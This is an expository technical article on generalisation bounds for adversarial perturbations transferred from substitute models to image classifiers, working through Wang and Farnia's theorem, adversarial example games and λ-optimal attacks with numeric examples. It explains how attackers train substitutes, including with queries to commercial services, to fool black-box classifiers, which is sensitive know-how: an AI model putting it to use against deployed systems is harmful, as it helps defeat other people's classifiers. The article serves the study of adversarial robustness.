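# Generalisation error bounds for adversarial perturbations from substitute models

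## Substitute models, transferred perturbations and the question of generalisation

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as the digit 7 to an image of a handwritten seven. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that makes the classifier assign a wrong label. Perturbations computed on one classifier often fool others too. An attacker who cannot inspect the classifier they want to fool, the target, can therefore compute perturbations on another classifier, the substitute, and send the altered inputs to the target. The attacker designs the attack on a limited sample of data, and it may succeed less often on inputs outside that sample. A generalisation error bound is a mathematical limit on the size of that drop in success.

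### Loss on a sample and loss on a distribution

In the standard set-up, an input x is a vector of d numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel, and y is its correct label. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how badly the output of a classifier f fits y. Neural networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

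Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss on n labelled examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The expected loss, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], is the average loss over the distribution that the examples come from, and it is what matters after training. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the distribution is unknown. A network with enough weights can memorise its training sample and reach an average loss near zero on it while its expected loss stays high. The accuracy gap measures this difference using accuracy, the share of examples labelled correctly. It is the accuracy on the training data minus the accuracy on test data not used in training.

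The comparison assumes that training examples and later examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, points out that a real attacker violates this assumption in two ways, by sending unusual inputs and by sending one successful input repeatedly. The bounds keep the assumption for the clean examples and then perturb each one. Their averages therefore describe an attack on typical inputs and offer little information about an attacker who needs only one mistake.

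### Perturbations that maximise the loss

Given a classifier f, a labelled input (x, y) and a budget ε, the usual definition of an adversarial perturbation is the solution δ of

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is a norm, which measures the size of δ, and the permitted perturbations form the norm ball of radius ε. Two common norms are the Euclidean length and the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. Researchers pick ε small enough that the original label is still correct for the altered image, so no one has to relabel each image by hand. Goodfellow calls the norm-ball problem a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, but remote from most practical security problems.

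The simplest way to attack the problem takes one step. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

An adversarial perturbation works because many tiny changes add up. If a linear model has 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a small digit image, and weights of average size 0.05, changing every pixel by 0.1 in the right direction shifts the output by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 3.9.

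Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of this kind and, whenever a step leaves the norm ball, moves the point back to the nearest point inside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached were tightly clustered, although the maxima were far apart. PGD thus seems to approximate the maximum loss well, but many different perturbations nearly attain it. This is a problem for any theory that assigns a single attack to each network.

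Adversarial training uses the same maximisation as a defence. It chooses the weights that minimise the average loss after an attacker has perturbed each training input to increase the loss as much as the budget allows.

An attack scheme is a rule δ(x, y) that assigns a perturbation to every labelled input. Because it is a rule and not a fixed set of altered images, the attacker can apply it to inputs outside the sample, and it makes sense to ask how well it works on them.

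### Why the attacker needs a substitute

Both gradient methods require the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, and computing it directly requires the network's weights. An attacker targeting a commercial image-recognition service sees at most its answers. The attacker can either query the service many times and estimate useful directions from the answers, or use the gradient of a different model. In the second approach, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the attacker typically trains a substitute model, computes perturbations on it with full access, and transfers them to the target.

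An attacker can train the substitute on data they collect themselves or on the target's answers to chosen queries. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used queries to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With 800 queries and a logistic regression substitute, which is far simpler than a deep network, they made Amazon's classifier mislabel 96% of the altered inputs and Google's 89%. An attacker who trains only on separate data depends more on luck, as Goodfellow notes, because the training does not fit the substitute to the target's decision boundary.

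### Two different gaps

The literature on transfer uses the word "generalisation" in two senses. In statistical learning theory, it refers to the step from a sample to the distribution behind it. The other sense is the step from one model to another. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that perturbed images made for one network also fooled others. They called this "cross model generalization" when the other network had different settings, such as its number of layers, and "cross training-set generalization" when it had learned from a disjoint set of examples. Both terms describe transfer between models, since the other training set matters only because it produces another network. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy asked in a section heading why adversarial examples "generalize", again meaning from model to model.

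The substitute-to-target gap appears when the data stay the same and only the model changes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, perturbed 1,000 images with an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, using the network ResNet-50 as the substitute. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of the perturbed images. VGG-16, another convolutional network, misclassified 36.5% of the same perturbed images, and ViT, which has the quite different transformer architecture, misclassified 7.5%.

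The transferability gap is the drop in an attack's success rate when the models stay the same and the data change. In a hypothetical example, an attacker develops an attack scheme on 1,000 images, and the target model misclassifies 60% of them after perturbation. On new images perturbed by the same rule, the target misclassifies 52%, so the gap is eight points. If the substitute misclassified 95% of the original 1,000 images after perturbation, the 35-point difference between substitute and target on those images would be separate from this gap, and more data of the same kind would not necessarily shrink it.

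Wang and Farnia's 2023 conference paper, *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, proves the central theorem on the subject, which bounds the transferability gap for a class of targets. The class contains every network that one architecture can produce with weights within set limits. An attack scheme's score is the lowest average loss that any network in the class reaches on the perturbed data, and the gap is the difference between the scheme's scores on the sample and on the distribution. The theorem therefore does not explain or limit a drop like the one from 99.6% to 7.5%. A small gap also does not mean that an attack succeeds, because a scheme that fails equally on the sample and on new data has no gap.

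### A function fixed in advance and a function chosen afterwards

Suppose that all losses lie between 0 and 1, and that someone fixes a classifier before drawing the sample. The n losses are then independent random numbers with the same mean, and their average is likely to fall close to it. Results of this type are concentration inequalities. The standard one is Hoeffding's, by which the chance that the average misses the mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting that chance equal to a tolerated failure probability ω and solving for t gives a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − ω:

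|average loss − expected loss| ≤ √( log(2/ω) / (2n) )

For n = 1,000 and ω = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.043, regardless of the classifier's complexity.

The calculation fails once the sample has influenced the choice of classifier. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the inputs, so that every classifier has an expected error of 0.5, and take 1,024 classifiers that each label inputs at random. On a sample of ten examples, each classifier has a 1/1,024 chance of getting all ten right, and the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. If one does, selecting it gives an error of 0 on the sample but an expected error of 0.5 on new data. Hoeffding's inequality with n = 10 would have put the limit at 0.43, which was correct for each classifier separately. It gave no guarantee for the selected classifier because the selection depends on the data, as the tutorial *Uniform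 error bounds for finite function classes* explains.

A limit that holds for every function in the class simultaneously also holds for whichever one is selected using the data. This property is called uniform convergence. For a finite class of N functions, it follows from the union bound, by which the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. The term log(2/ω) becomes log(2N/ω). In the coin-flip example, the limit rises from 0.43 to 0.73, which is above the gap of 0.5 that the selection produced. The increase is smaller with a larger sample. At n = 1,000 and ω = 0.05, a choice among a thousand functions raises the limit from 0.043 to 0.073, and a choice among a million raises it to 0.094.

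With transferred perturbations, both the attack scheme δ and the target f can depend on the sample. If both are fixed in advance, the perturbed losses ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ(xᵢ, yᵢ)), yᵢ) are independent, and Hoeffding's inequality is enough to bound the generalisation error. But the attacker normally trains the substitute on the sample and derives δ from the substitute. The target with the lowest average loss on the perturbed sample also depends on the data. A bound that holds simultaneously for all pairs of substitute and target covers both dependencies.

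### How strongly a network reacts to change

A class of neural networks with continuous weights contains infinitely many functions, so the union bound does not apply to it directly. Proofs therefore use a finite set of representative functions, chosen so that every network in the class behaves almost like one of them. The number needed depends on how much the outputs change when the inputs or weights change slightly.

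A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The function 3x is Lipschitz with constant 3, so moving x by 0.1 moves the output by 0.3.

A function is smooth if its gradient is Lipschitz, and λ-smooth if the gradient's Lipschitz constant is λ. The function 2x² has slope 4x, so it is 4-smooth. Moving x from 1 to 1.1, for example, changes the slope from 4 to 4.4. Being smooth and being Lipschitz are separate properties, and neither implies the other. The slope of 2x² grows without limit, so the function is not Lipschitz on the whole real line. The absolute value |x| is Lipschitz with constant 1 but not smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The popular activation function ReLU, max(0, x), has the same kind of kink, and Wang and Farnia's assumptions on the substitute exclude it.

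The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3, since (1, 0) becomes (3, 0) and no vector grows by more. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies an activation function. If the activations are Lipschitz with constant 1, the product of the layers' spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant for the network. Two layers with norms 3 and 2 give a constant of 6, and ten layers with norm 2 each give 1,024. The theorem uses this product, although the network's true sensitivity may be far lower, since the direction one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most.

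## How transferability and its generalisation gap are defined

*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) treats transfer as a worst-case problem. The attacker cannot query the target network and knows only a class of classifiers that contains it, such as all networks of one architecture. The attacker also has a reference dataset similar to the target's training data. Any member of the class might be the target, so the attacker looks for perturbations that work even against the member most robust to them.

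### The adversarial example game

The game has two moves. The attacker first picks an attack scheme δ from a permitted set Δ, for instance all rules whose perturbations stay within the budget ε. A second player then looks at δ and picks the weights v of a classifier f_v, from a permitted set V, to make the loss on the perturbed data as small as possible. The attacker's problem is therefore a max-min problem:

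max over δ in Δ of [ min over v in V of E[ℓ(f_v(X + δ(X, Y)), Y)] ]

In the simple case of two classes labelled +1 and −1, linear classifiers trained by logistic regression and a maximum-norm budget, Bose and colleagues showed that the best scheme is δ(x, y) = −y·ε·sign(w\*), where w\* is the weight vector of the best answering classifier, provided none of its entries is zero. The scheme shifts every input of a class by the same amount towards the decision boundary. It works against linear classifiers in general because their outputs depend mostly on the average position of each class.

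For image classifiers, they trained two networks against each other: a generator that produces perturbations and a classifier that tries to label the perturbed images correctly. The generator also takes a random number as input, so it can perturb the same image in different ways. They tested the generator on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against ResNet-18 networks trained on separate portions of the data. It fooled these unseen networks 87.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the best of four earlier methods.

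### The order of the moves

Adversarial training uses the same loss with the moves reversed:

min over v in V of [ max over δ in Δ of E[ℓ(f_v(X + δ(X, Y)), Y)] ]

The attacker now moves second, which is an advantage, so the max-min value cannot exceed the min-max value. For any scheme δ₀ and any classifier f₀, the lowest loss of any classifier against δ₀ is at most the loss of f₀ against δ₀, which is at most the highest loss of f₀ against any scheme.

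*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on the number line where the two values differ. Half of the data have label −1 and are at 0. The other half have label +1 and are at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker may move each point by at most 1. The two classifiers are f₁, which predicts +1 to the left of −1/2, and f₂, which predicts +1 to the right of 1/2.

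If the classifier moves first and picks f₁, the attacker moves the points at 0 to −1 and the points with label +1 to 0, and f₁ misclassifies every point. The mirror image of this attack does the same to f₂, so the min-max error is 1. If the attacker moves first and has to send all the points at 0 to the same place, say to 1, the classifier does best with f₁, which labels those points correctly and errs only on the points with label +1. The max-min error is therefore 1/2.

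A pure equilibrium is a non-randomised scheme and a non-randomised classifier that are each the best reply to the other. If one existed, the game would have the same value whoever moved first, so this game has none. If the attacker instead tosses a coin to send each point at 0 to −1 or 1, and the defender tosses a coin to choose between f₁ and f₂, the error is 3/4 whoever moves first. Meunier and colleagues proved that the two orders give equal values in general when the loss is bounded and both players may randomise.

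Other results depend on the options available to the players. Bose and colleagues proved that the order of play makes no difference if the loss and the class of classifiers are convex and the generator can realise any perturbation within the budget, but networks of a fixed architecture do not form a convex class. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proves that a pure equilibrium exists for two labels when the loss counts errors and the classifier may use practically any region of the input space as its decision region. By contrast, *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that no pure equilibrium exists in a two-label game where the attacker pays a penalty for perturbing.

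None of the positive results covers the setting of Wang and Farnia's theorem, a deterministic attack scheme against networks with limited weights. As Wang and Farnia note, the max-min problem and adversarial training may then share no solution, so the perturbations from adversarial training may not be the most transferable. This does not affect the definition of the gap, which applies to each scheme separately and does not require an equilibrium.

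### The two scores and the gap

Once the scheme is fixed, only the inner minimum of the game remains. It is the transferability score, and it comes in two versions. The empirical score uses the n sampled points:

L̂(δ) = min over v in V of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_v(xᵢ + δ(xᵢ, yᵢ)), yᵢ)

The population score uses the whole distribution:

L(δ) = min over v in V of E[ℓ(f_v(X + δ(X, Y)), Y)]

Bose and colleagues had already studied this quantity for the cross-entropy loss under the name F-entropy, where F is the class of classifiers. It never increases when the class grows, because a larger class gives more classifiers to choose from. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to a class, and scores for attacks on small networks and on large ones are not directly comparable.

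Wang and Farnia define the transferability gap as the difference between the two versions:

gap(δ) = L̂(δ) − L(δ)

The gap is the sample loss minus the expected loss. Learning theorists normally subtract the other way, because a classifier that overfits has a lower loss on its sample than on new data. An attacker wants a high loss, so an attack that overfits has a higher loss on its sample than on new data, and its gap is positive. If L̂(δ) is 1.50 and L(δ) is 1.20, the attack's expected loss on new data is 0.30 lower than its sample loss.

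An upper bound on the gap limits this loss of strength. If the gap is at most B, then L(δ) ≥ L̂(δ) − B, so every network in the target class has an expected loss of at least L̂(δ) − B on the perturbed data. For example, if L̂(δ) is 1.50 and B is 0.40, no target in the class can have an expected loss below 1.10. This guarantee requires the exact value of L̂(δ), which is hard to get. The attacker can train a network on the perturbed sample and measure its loss, but another network in the class may reach a lower one, in which case the attacker overestimates both L̂(δ) and the guarantee.

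A negative gap means that the attack is stronger on the distribution than on the sample. For a scheme chosen before the sample is drawn, the gap is zero or negative on average, because the best answer to the perturbed sample can fit chance features of that sample, which lowers the empirical score. In general, the average of a minimum is at most the minimum of the averages, a fact that *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?* (Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues, 2022) also uses. The gap can be positive on average only when the scheme depends on the sample, as it does when the attacker trains the substitute on it.

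### Bounding a difference of two minima

The gap is awkward to bound directly because its two minima may belong to different targets. Wang and Farnia get around this in the last step of their proof with an elementary inequality. Write A(v) for the average loss of target v on the perturbed sample and P(v) for its expected loss on the perturbed distribution. Then

min A − min P ≤ max over v of [A(v) − P(v)]

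To prove it, let v° be a target with the lowest expected loss, so that min P = P(v°). The lowest sample loss is no greater than the sample loss of v°, which gives min A ≤ A(v°). Therefore

min A − min P ≤ A(v°) − P(v°) ≤ max over v of [A(v) − P(v)]

The following example has two targets.

| | Loss on the sample | Loss on the distribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
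| Target 2 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Lowest loss (score) | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The best answer comes from target 2 on the sample and from target 1 on the distribution. The gap is 0.38 − 0.30 = 0.08, which is below the largest difference of 0.10.

The inequality can be much looser than this. If we add a third target with a loss of 0.90 on the sample and 0.50 on the distribution, the largest difference rises to 0.40. Both scores and the gap stay the same, because the third target is never the best answer.

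The middle expression in the proof, A(v°) − P(v°), gives a tighter bound because it involves only one target. If the scheme is fixed in advance, v° is fixed too, and Hoeffding's inequality can be applied to it alone. For losses between 0 and 1, n = 1,000 and a failure probability of 0.05, the one-sided inequality limits the gap to 0.039, however large the target class is. This doesn't work when the scheme comes from a substitute trained on the sample, so Wang and Farnia's theorem bounds A(v) − P(v) for all substitutes and targets at once. That is enough to bound the gap, but it may be stricter than necessary.

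### A small gap does not mean a strong attack

The scheme δ(x, y) = 0 leaves every input unchanged. Its empirical score is the lowest loss that any network in the class reaches on the clean sample, and its population score is the lowest expected loss on clean data. Since the scheme does not depend on the sample, the limit of 0.039 applies to it, so its gap is small even though it has no adversarial effect.

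Suppose the zero perturbation scores 0.05 on the sample and 0.06 on the distribution, a gap of −0.01. The earlier scheme scores 1.50 and 1.20, a gap of 0.30. The earlier scheme is by far the better attack despite its much larger gap, so an attacker who chose the scheme with the smaller gap would end up with the zero perturbation, which is useless.

Ozdaglar and colleagues found the same weakness in a more general setting, where a learner commits to a choice and an opponent then gives the most damaging reply. They constructed simple examples in which the sample and population objectives differ little but the learner's choice is still not a good one. They proposed measuring how far the choice falls short of the best possible one on the distribution. For transferred perturbations, this shortfall would be the highest population score of any permitted scheme minus the population score of δ, and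 a bound on the transferability gap does not limit it. If the best permitted scheme scored 1.60, the zero perturbation would fall short by 1.54.

### Deployed targets do not answer the attack

The minimum in the score is taken over classifiers that respond to the attack. The best response is the network that perfect training on perturbed inputs with their correct labels would produce. A deployed target has usually not adapted in this way, because its owner trained it on clean data before the attack existed. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, therefore model transfer attacks as a game in which both sides move at the same time and neither adapts to the other. Experimenters such as Wang and colleagues also test fixed targets and measure the transferability rate, which is the share of perturbed inputs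 that a given target misclassifies.

A high score still guarantees a high expected loss on any fixed target in the class, because every target's expected loss is at least L(δ). A low score guarantees almost nothing about a fixed target, because it shows only that some network in the class has a low expected loss under the attack, and that network may not be the actual target.

How a target was trained makes a large difference. The generator of Bose and colleagues, which fooled ordinary ResNet-18 networks 87.0% of the time, raised the error of a public adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model only from 12.9% to 21.6%. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks across 181 models and found that attacks work better when the substitute and target have both been hardened against attacks, or neither has. Against unhardened CIFAR-10 targets, unhardened substitutes lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points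 more, on average, than the best hardened substitute did. If a class contains both kinds of network, the score reflects only the network that best resists the attack.

### Perturbations that reveal the label

An attack scheme δ(x, y) depends on the correct label y, so the perturbation can carry information about y. The answering classifier in the game can use this information, but a classifier trained on clean data has never learned to do so.

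Let each input be a single number, 0.1 for label +1 and −0.1 for label −1, with both labels equally common. The attacker may change it by up to 0.2, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The target, trained on clean data, predicts the sign of the input. The target class also contains the reversed classifier, which predicts the opposite sign. Consider three schemes:

| Scheme | Input for label +1 | Input for label −1 | Error of the clean-trained target | Population score |
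|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change: δ = 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversal: δ = −0.2y | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Erasure: δ = −0.1y | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The reversal makes the deployed target wrong every time, but it scores 0, the same as doing nothing, because the reversed classifier predicts the label from the perturbed input without error. The erasure makes the two labels indistinguishable, so no classifier can do better than chance. It has the highest score any scheme can reach here, but it makes the deployed target wrong only half as often as the reversal does.

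The reversed classifier is a realistic member of the class. If a class of networks is defined by limits on the norms of the weight matrices, as in Wang and Farnia's theorem, it contains the negative of each of its networks, because changing the sign of the last matrix leaves its norms unchanged.

Because real targets usually perform well on clean data, Bose and colleagues added a second term to the game, a multiple of the answering classifier's loss on the clean reference data. They report that this term was essential for their most effective attacks. If the term has a weight of 1 in the example, any classifier that gains on the reversed inputs loses equally on the clean ones, so the reversal now scores 1. The erasure scores 0.5 and the zero perturbation scores 0. These scores match how often each scheme fools the deployed target. Wang and Farnia's score has no clean-data term.

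Classifiers do learn to exploit such perturbations. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an image classifier partly on inputs perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that uses the correct label. On new images, the trained network correctly labelled 76.6% of the clean ones and between 86% and 89% of the perturbed ones, depending on the size of the perturbation. They called this effect label leaking and attributed it to the simple, predictable change that a one-step attack makes. It disappeared when they used an iterated attack or one that did not use the correct label. The score therefore understates an attack's effect on a clean-trained target by an amount that depends on how easily a network in the class can recognise the pattern of the perturbations.

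## How a smooth substitute determines its attack

Wang and Farnia's theorem holds for every substitute in a class at once, so its proof needs a rule that gives each substitute exactly one attack scheme. The rule must also give similar substitutes similar attacks, because the proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite set of representatives. An attack confined to a norm ball can violate both requirements.

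### Ties and jumps in the norm ball

Take an input that is a single number u, and suppose that near zero the substitute's loss for the correct label is, up to a constant,

g(u) = s·u²/2 + a·u

Here s > 0 is the curvature of the loss and a is its slope at zero. An attacker who may move the input x = 0 by at most ε gets the highest loss at δ = ε if a is positive and at δ = −ε if a is negative. If a is zero, both give the same loss. Retraining the substitute on a slightly different sample might change a from 0.01 to −0.01. The loss would hardly change, but the attack would switch from δ = ε to δ = −ε.

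The PGD runs of Mądry and colleagues suggest that near ties of this kind are common in real networks. Wang and Farnia say they did not analyse the norm-ball attack directly because it may not have a unique maximiser. Finding even one maximiser can be infeasible. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) proved in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding a worst-case perturbation is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no efficient algorithm is likely to solve every case.

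One way out is to study the perturbation that an algorithm actually computes. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, did this for adversarial training. In the Euclidean norm, the one-step attack moves the input a distance ε in the direction of the loss gradient:

δ = ε · ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖

This attack is unique unless the gradient is zero, but it is unstable when the gradient is close to zero. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient at zero is a, so the one-step attack makes the same jump as the exact attack. Farnia and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming that the gradient has length at least κ > 0 at every point within ε of a possible input. Under that assumption, the attacks on two networks at the same point differ by at most 2ε/κ times the difference between the networks' gradients.

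They supported the assumption with a plot of gradient lengths at the training images only, for networks whose weight matrices they had rescaled to keep the spectral norms small. The assumption covers all possible inputs and their surroundings, and it fails if the loss has a minimum or a maximum anywhere in that region.

### A price in place of a budget

Sinha and colleagues removed the ball constraint to train classifiers that withstand a shift of the whole data distribution. They measured the shift by a Wasserstein distance, here the smallest average squared Euclidean distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. An adversary with a fixed limit on this average can move some inputs a long way and others hardly at all. Sinha and colleagues then replaced the limit with a penalty proportional to the squared distance each input moves, which lets the adversary move any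 input any distance.

Wang and Farnia use the same penalty to define an attack. For a substitute h_w with weights w, an attack scheme is λ-optimal if it solves

maximise E[ℓ(h_w(X + δ(X, Y)), Y)] − (λ/2)·E[‖δ(X, Y)‖²] over all schemes δ

A higher λ makes movement more expensive and the perturbations smaller. No constraint links the perturbation of one input to that of another, so the problem splits into a separate problem for each labelled input:

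maximise ℓ(h_w(x + δ), y) − (λ/2)·‖δ‖² over all vectors δ

The data distribution does not appear in the attack rule, so the same rule is λ-optimal for the sample and for the whole distribution. The attack depends on the sample only through the substitute's weights and the choice of λ.

In the one-dimensional example, the attacker at x = 0 now maximises s·δ²/2 + a·δ − λ·δ²/2. If s is less than λ, the maximum is at δ = a/(λ − s), provided this point lies in the region where the formula for g holds. For s = 1 and λ = 2, the attack is δ = a, so it no longer jumps when a changes from 0.01 to −0.01 but changes by the same small amount.

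### The fixed-point equation

Write g(x) for the substitute's loss ℓ(h_w(x), y) with the label held fixed. If g is λ-smooth, the penalty term bends downwards at least as fast as the loss can bend upwards. The objective g(x + δ) − (λ/2)·‖δ‖² is therefore concave in δ: it has no dips between peaks, and every point with zero gradient is a global maximum. Setting the gradient to zero gives ∇g(x + δ) − λδ = 0, or

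δ = (1/λ) · ∇g(x + δ)

This is a fixed-point equation because δ appears on both sides. The one-step attack uses the gradient at the original input, while the λ-optimal attack uses the gradient at the perturbed input, which the attacker doesn't know until they solve the equation.

The reverse problem is easy. Let z = x + δ be the perturbed input. Then the equation becomes

z − (1/λ)·∇g(z) = x

The left-hand side is one step of gradient descent on the loss, starting from z with step size 1/λ. So the perturbed input is the point from which one such step leads back to x. If T denotes this step, T(z) = z − (1/λ)·∇g(z), the attack is

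δ(x, y) = T⁻¹(x) − x

This is the formula in Wang and Farnia's Proposition 1. By that proposition, a λ-smooth loss has exactly one λ-optimal attack, and inverting T produces it.

Wang and Farnia describe the result as a one-to-one correspondence between smooth classifiers and optimal attacks, although strictly some networks share an attack. Two networks with different weights have the same attack if they compute the same function. So do networks whose losses differ only by a constant, because the constant does not change the gradient. For example, all networks that ignore their input have the attack δ = 0. When T is invertible, the attack at every input determines the loss up to a constant. This is because λδ is the loss gradient at the perturbed input, so the attack gives the gradient everywhere. The theorem requires only that each network determines its attack.

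### Where uniqueness fails

Proposition 1 assumes that the loss is λ-smooth, which allows its smoothness constant to equal λ. In that case uniqueness can fail. Set a = 0 and s = λ in the example, so that the loss is λu²/2 near zero. At x = 0 the attacker maximises

λδ²/2 − λδ²/2 = 0

Every small δ gives the same objective value. Because the objective is concave, this value is its global maximum, so all these δ are λ-optimal. T also has no inverse at x = 0, because T(z) = z − (1/λ)·λz = 0 for every z near zero, so a whole interval of perturbed inputs maps to x = 0.

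The published proof shows that the objective is concave, which guarantees that any point with zero gradient is a maximum but not that the maximum is unique. The maximum is unique if the smoothness constant is strictly below λ, because the objective then curves downwards in every direction at a rate of at least λ minus that constant. Sinha and colleagues call this property strong concavity. Farnia and colleagues had also stated the condition as a strict inequality.

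Attacks become unstable before s reaches λ. With s = 1.99 and λ = 2, the formula a/(λ − s) gives δ = 100a, so changing the slope from 0.01 to −0.01 moves the attack from 1 to −1, if the formula for g holds that far out. A useful theorem therefore needs a gap between the smoothness constant and λ. Wang and Farnia's theorem assumes that, for some τ > 0, an upper bound on the smoothness constant is at most (1 − τ)·λ for every substitute in the class, so the flaw in the proposition doesn't carry over to the theorem.

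The margin τ also gives a way to compute the attack. Start from any δ₀ and repeatedly substitute it into the right-hand side of the fixed-point equation:

δₖ₊₁ = (1/λ) · ∇g(x + δₖ)

If two starting points are a distance r apart, their gradients differ by at most (1 − τ)·λ·r. Dividing the gradients by λ gives the next two values, which are therefore at most (1 − τ)·r apart. This makes each step a contraction, a map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1, and repeating it from any starting point converges to its only fixed point. With τ = 0.5, each step at least halves the remaining distance to that point.

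### A worked example

Let the substitute be h(x) = 2x, which predicts label +1 when its output is positive, and let the loss be the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·h(x))). For label +1, the loss is g(x) = log(1 + e^(−2x)), with slope −2/(1 + e^(2x)) and a second derivative of at most 1. The smoothness constant is therefore 1. With λ = 2, this is half of λ, so τ = 0.5.

At x = 1 the fixed-point equation is

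δ = −1 / (1 + e^(2(1 + δ)))

Starting from δ = 0, the first three steps give −0.119, −0.147 and −0.154, and the sequence converges to about −0.156. Each step reduces the error by about three quarters, more than the guaranteed half, because the loss curves less at this input than at the point where it curves most.

At the perturbed input, 0.844, the slope of the loss is −0.312, so a gradient descent step of size 1/2 leads back to the original input, 0.844 + 0.156 = 1. The attack raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.170, but the substitute still predicts +1. A λ-optimal attack doesn't have to fool the substitute, because it moves the input only while the loss grows faster than the penalty.

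The attack moves an input farther if it starts near the decision boundary. At x = 0.1 with the same λ, the attack is δ = −0.803, which takes the input to −0.703 and changes the prediction. A norm-ball attack would move both inputs by the same distance ε, because this loss keeps rising as the input falls.

### How large the perturbation can be

The fixed-point equation limits the size of the attack as well. Its length is the length of a loss gradient divided by λ, and that gradient cannot be longer than the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the input. Wang and Farnia assume that the loss is 1-Lipschitz in the network's output. If the network has weight matrices W₀, …, W_L and the activation before matrix Wᵢ is γᵢ-Lipschitz, with γ₀ = 1, a Lipschitz constant for the whole network is the product

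L_w = γ₀‖W₀‖ · γ₁‖W₁‖ · … · γ_L‖W_L‖

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the spectral norm. Wang and Farnia thus obtain, for every labelled input,

‖δ(x, y)‖ ≤ L_w / λ

In the worked example this limit is 2/2 = 1, and the attacks had lengths 0.156 and 0.803.

An attacker can enlarge the perturbations by lowering λ, but λ has to stay above the smoothness constant of the loss, which also grows with the weights. Farnia and colleagues bound this constant, and the chain rule explains the form of their bound. The gradient of a network is a product of weight matrices and activation slopes, and changing the input changes those slopes.

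Suppose for simplicity that every activation is 1-Lipschitz and 1-smooth, as the hyperbolic tangent and the exponential linear unit (ELU) are. The signal that leaves matrix Wᵢ moves at most ‖W₀‖ · … · ‖Wᵢ‖ times as far as the input, and the slopes of the next activation change by at most the same amount. The remaining factors in the gradient multiply this change by at most L_w. Adding the changes at all activations, and a last term for the curvature of the loss itself, gives the bound

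smoothness constant ≤ L_w · S_w

where S_w is the sum of the partial products of the norms. For three weight matrices,

S_w = ‖W₀‖ + ‖W₀‖‖W₁‖ + ‖W₀‖‖W₁‖‖W₂‖

The theorem's condition is then λ(1 − τ) ≥ L_w · S_w. Rearranging it gives L_w/λ ≤ (1 − τ)/S_w, and combining this with the size limit gives a cap that no longer contains λ:

‖δ(x, y)‖ ≤ (1 − τ) / S_w

For three layers and τ = 0.5, S_w is 3 when every norm is 1 and 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 when every norm is 2, so the caps are 0.167 and 0.036 respectively. Adding layers lowers the cap even when every norm stays at 1. With ten layers, it is 0.05.

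In the conference paper and in the 2022 preprint by Wang and Farnia, the theorem is stated with a slightly different condition, in which every term of the sum is the full product L_w instead of a partial product. For three layers of norm 2, the sum would then be 24 and the cap 0.021. This looks like a misprint, because the proof uses partial products and the printed condition would be too weak for it if the norms were below 1. With three norms of 0.5, the proof requires λ(1 − τ) to be at least 0.109, while the printed condition requires only 0.047.

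The worked example shows how cautious the product bound can be. Its single weight matrix has norm 2, so L_w and S_w are both 2 and the bound on the smoothness constant is 4. The true constant is 1. With τ = 0.5, the theorem requires λ ≥ 8, although λ = 2 already left the same margin. The difference affects the attack considerably:

| Original input | λ | Perturbation | Perturbed input |
|---|---|---|---|
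| 1 | 2 | −0.156 | 0.844 |
| 1 | 8 | −0.031 | 0.969 |
| 0.1 | 2 | −0.803 | −0.703 |
| 0.1 | 8 | −0.129 | −0.029 |

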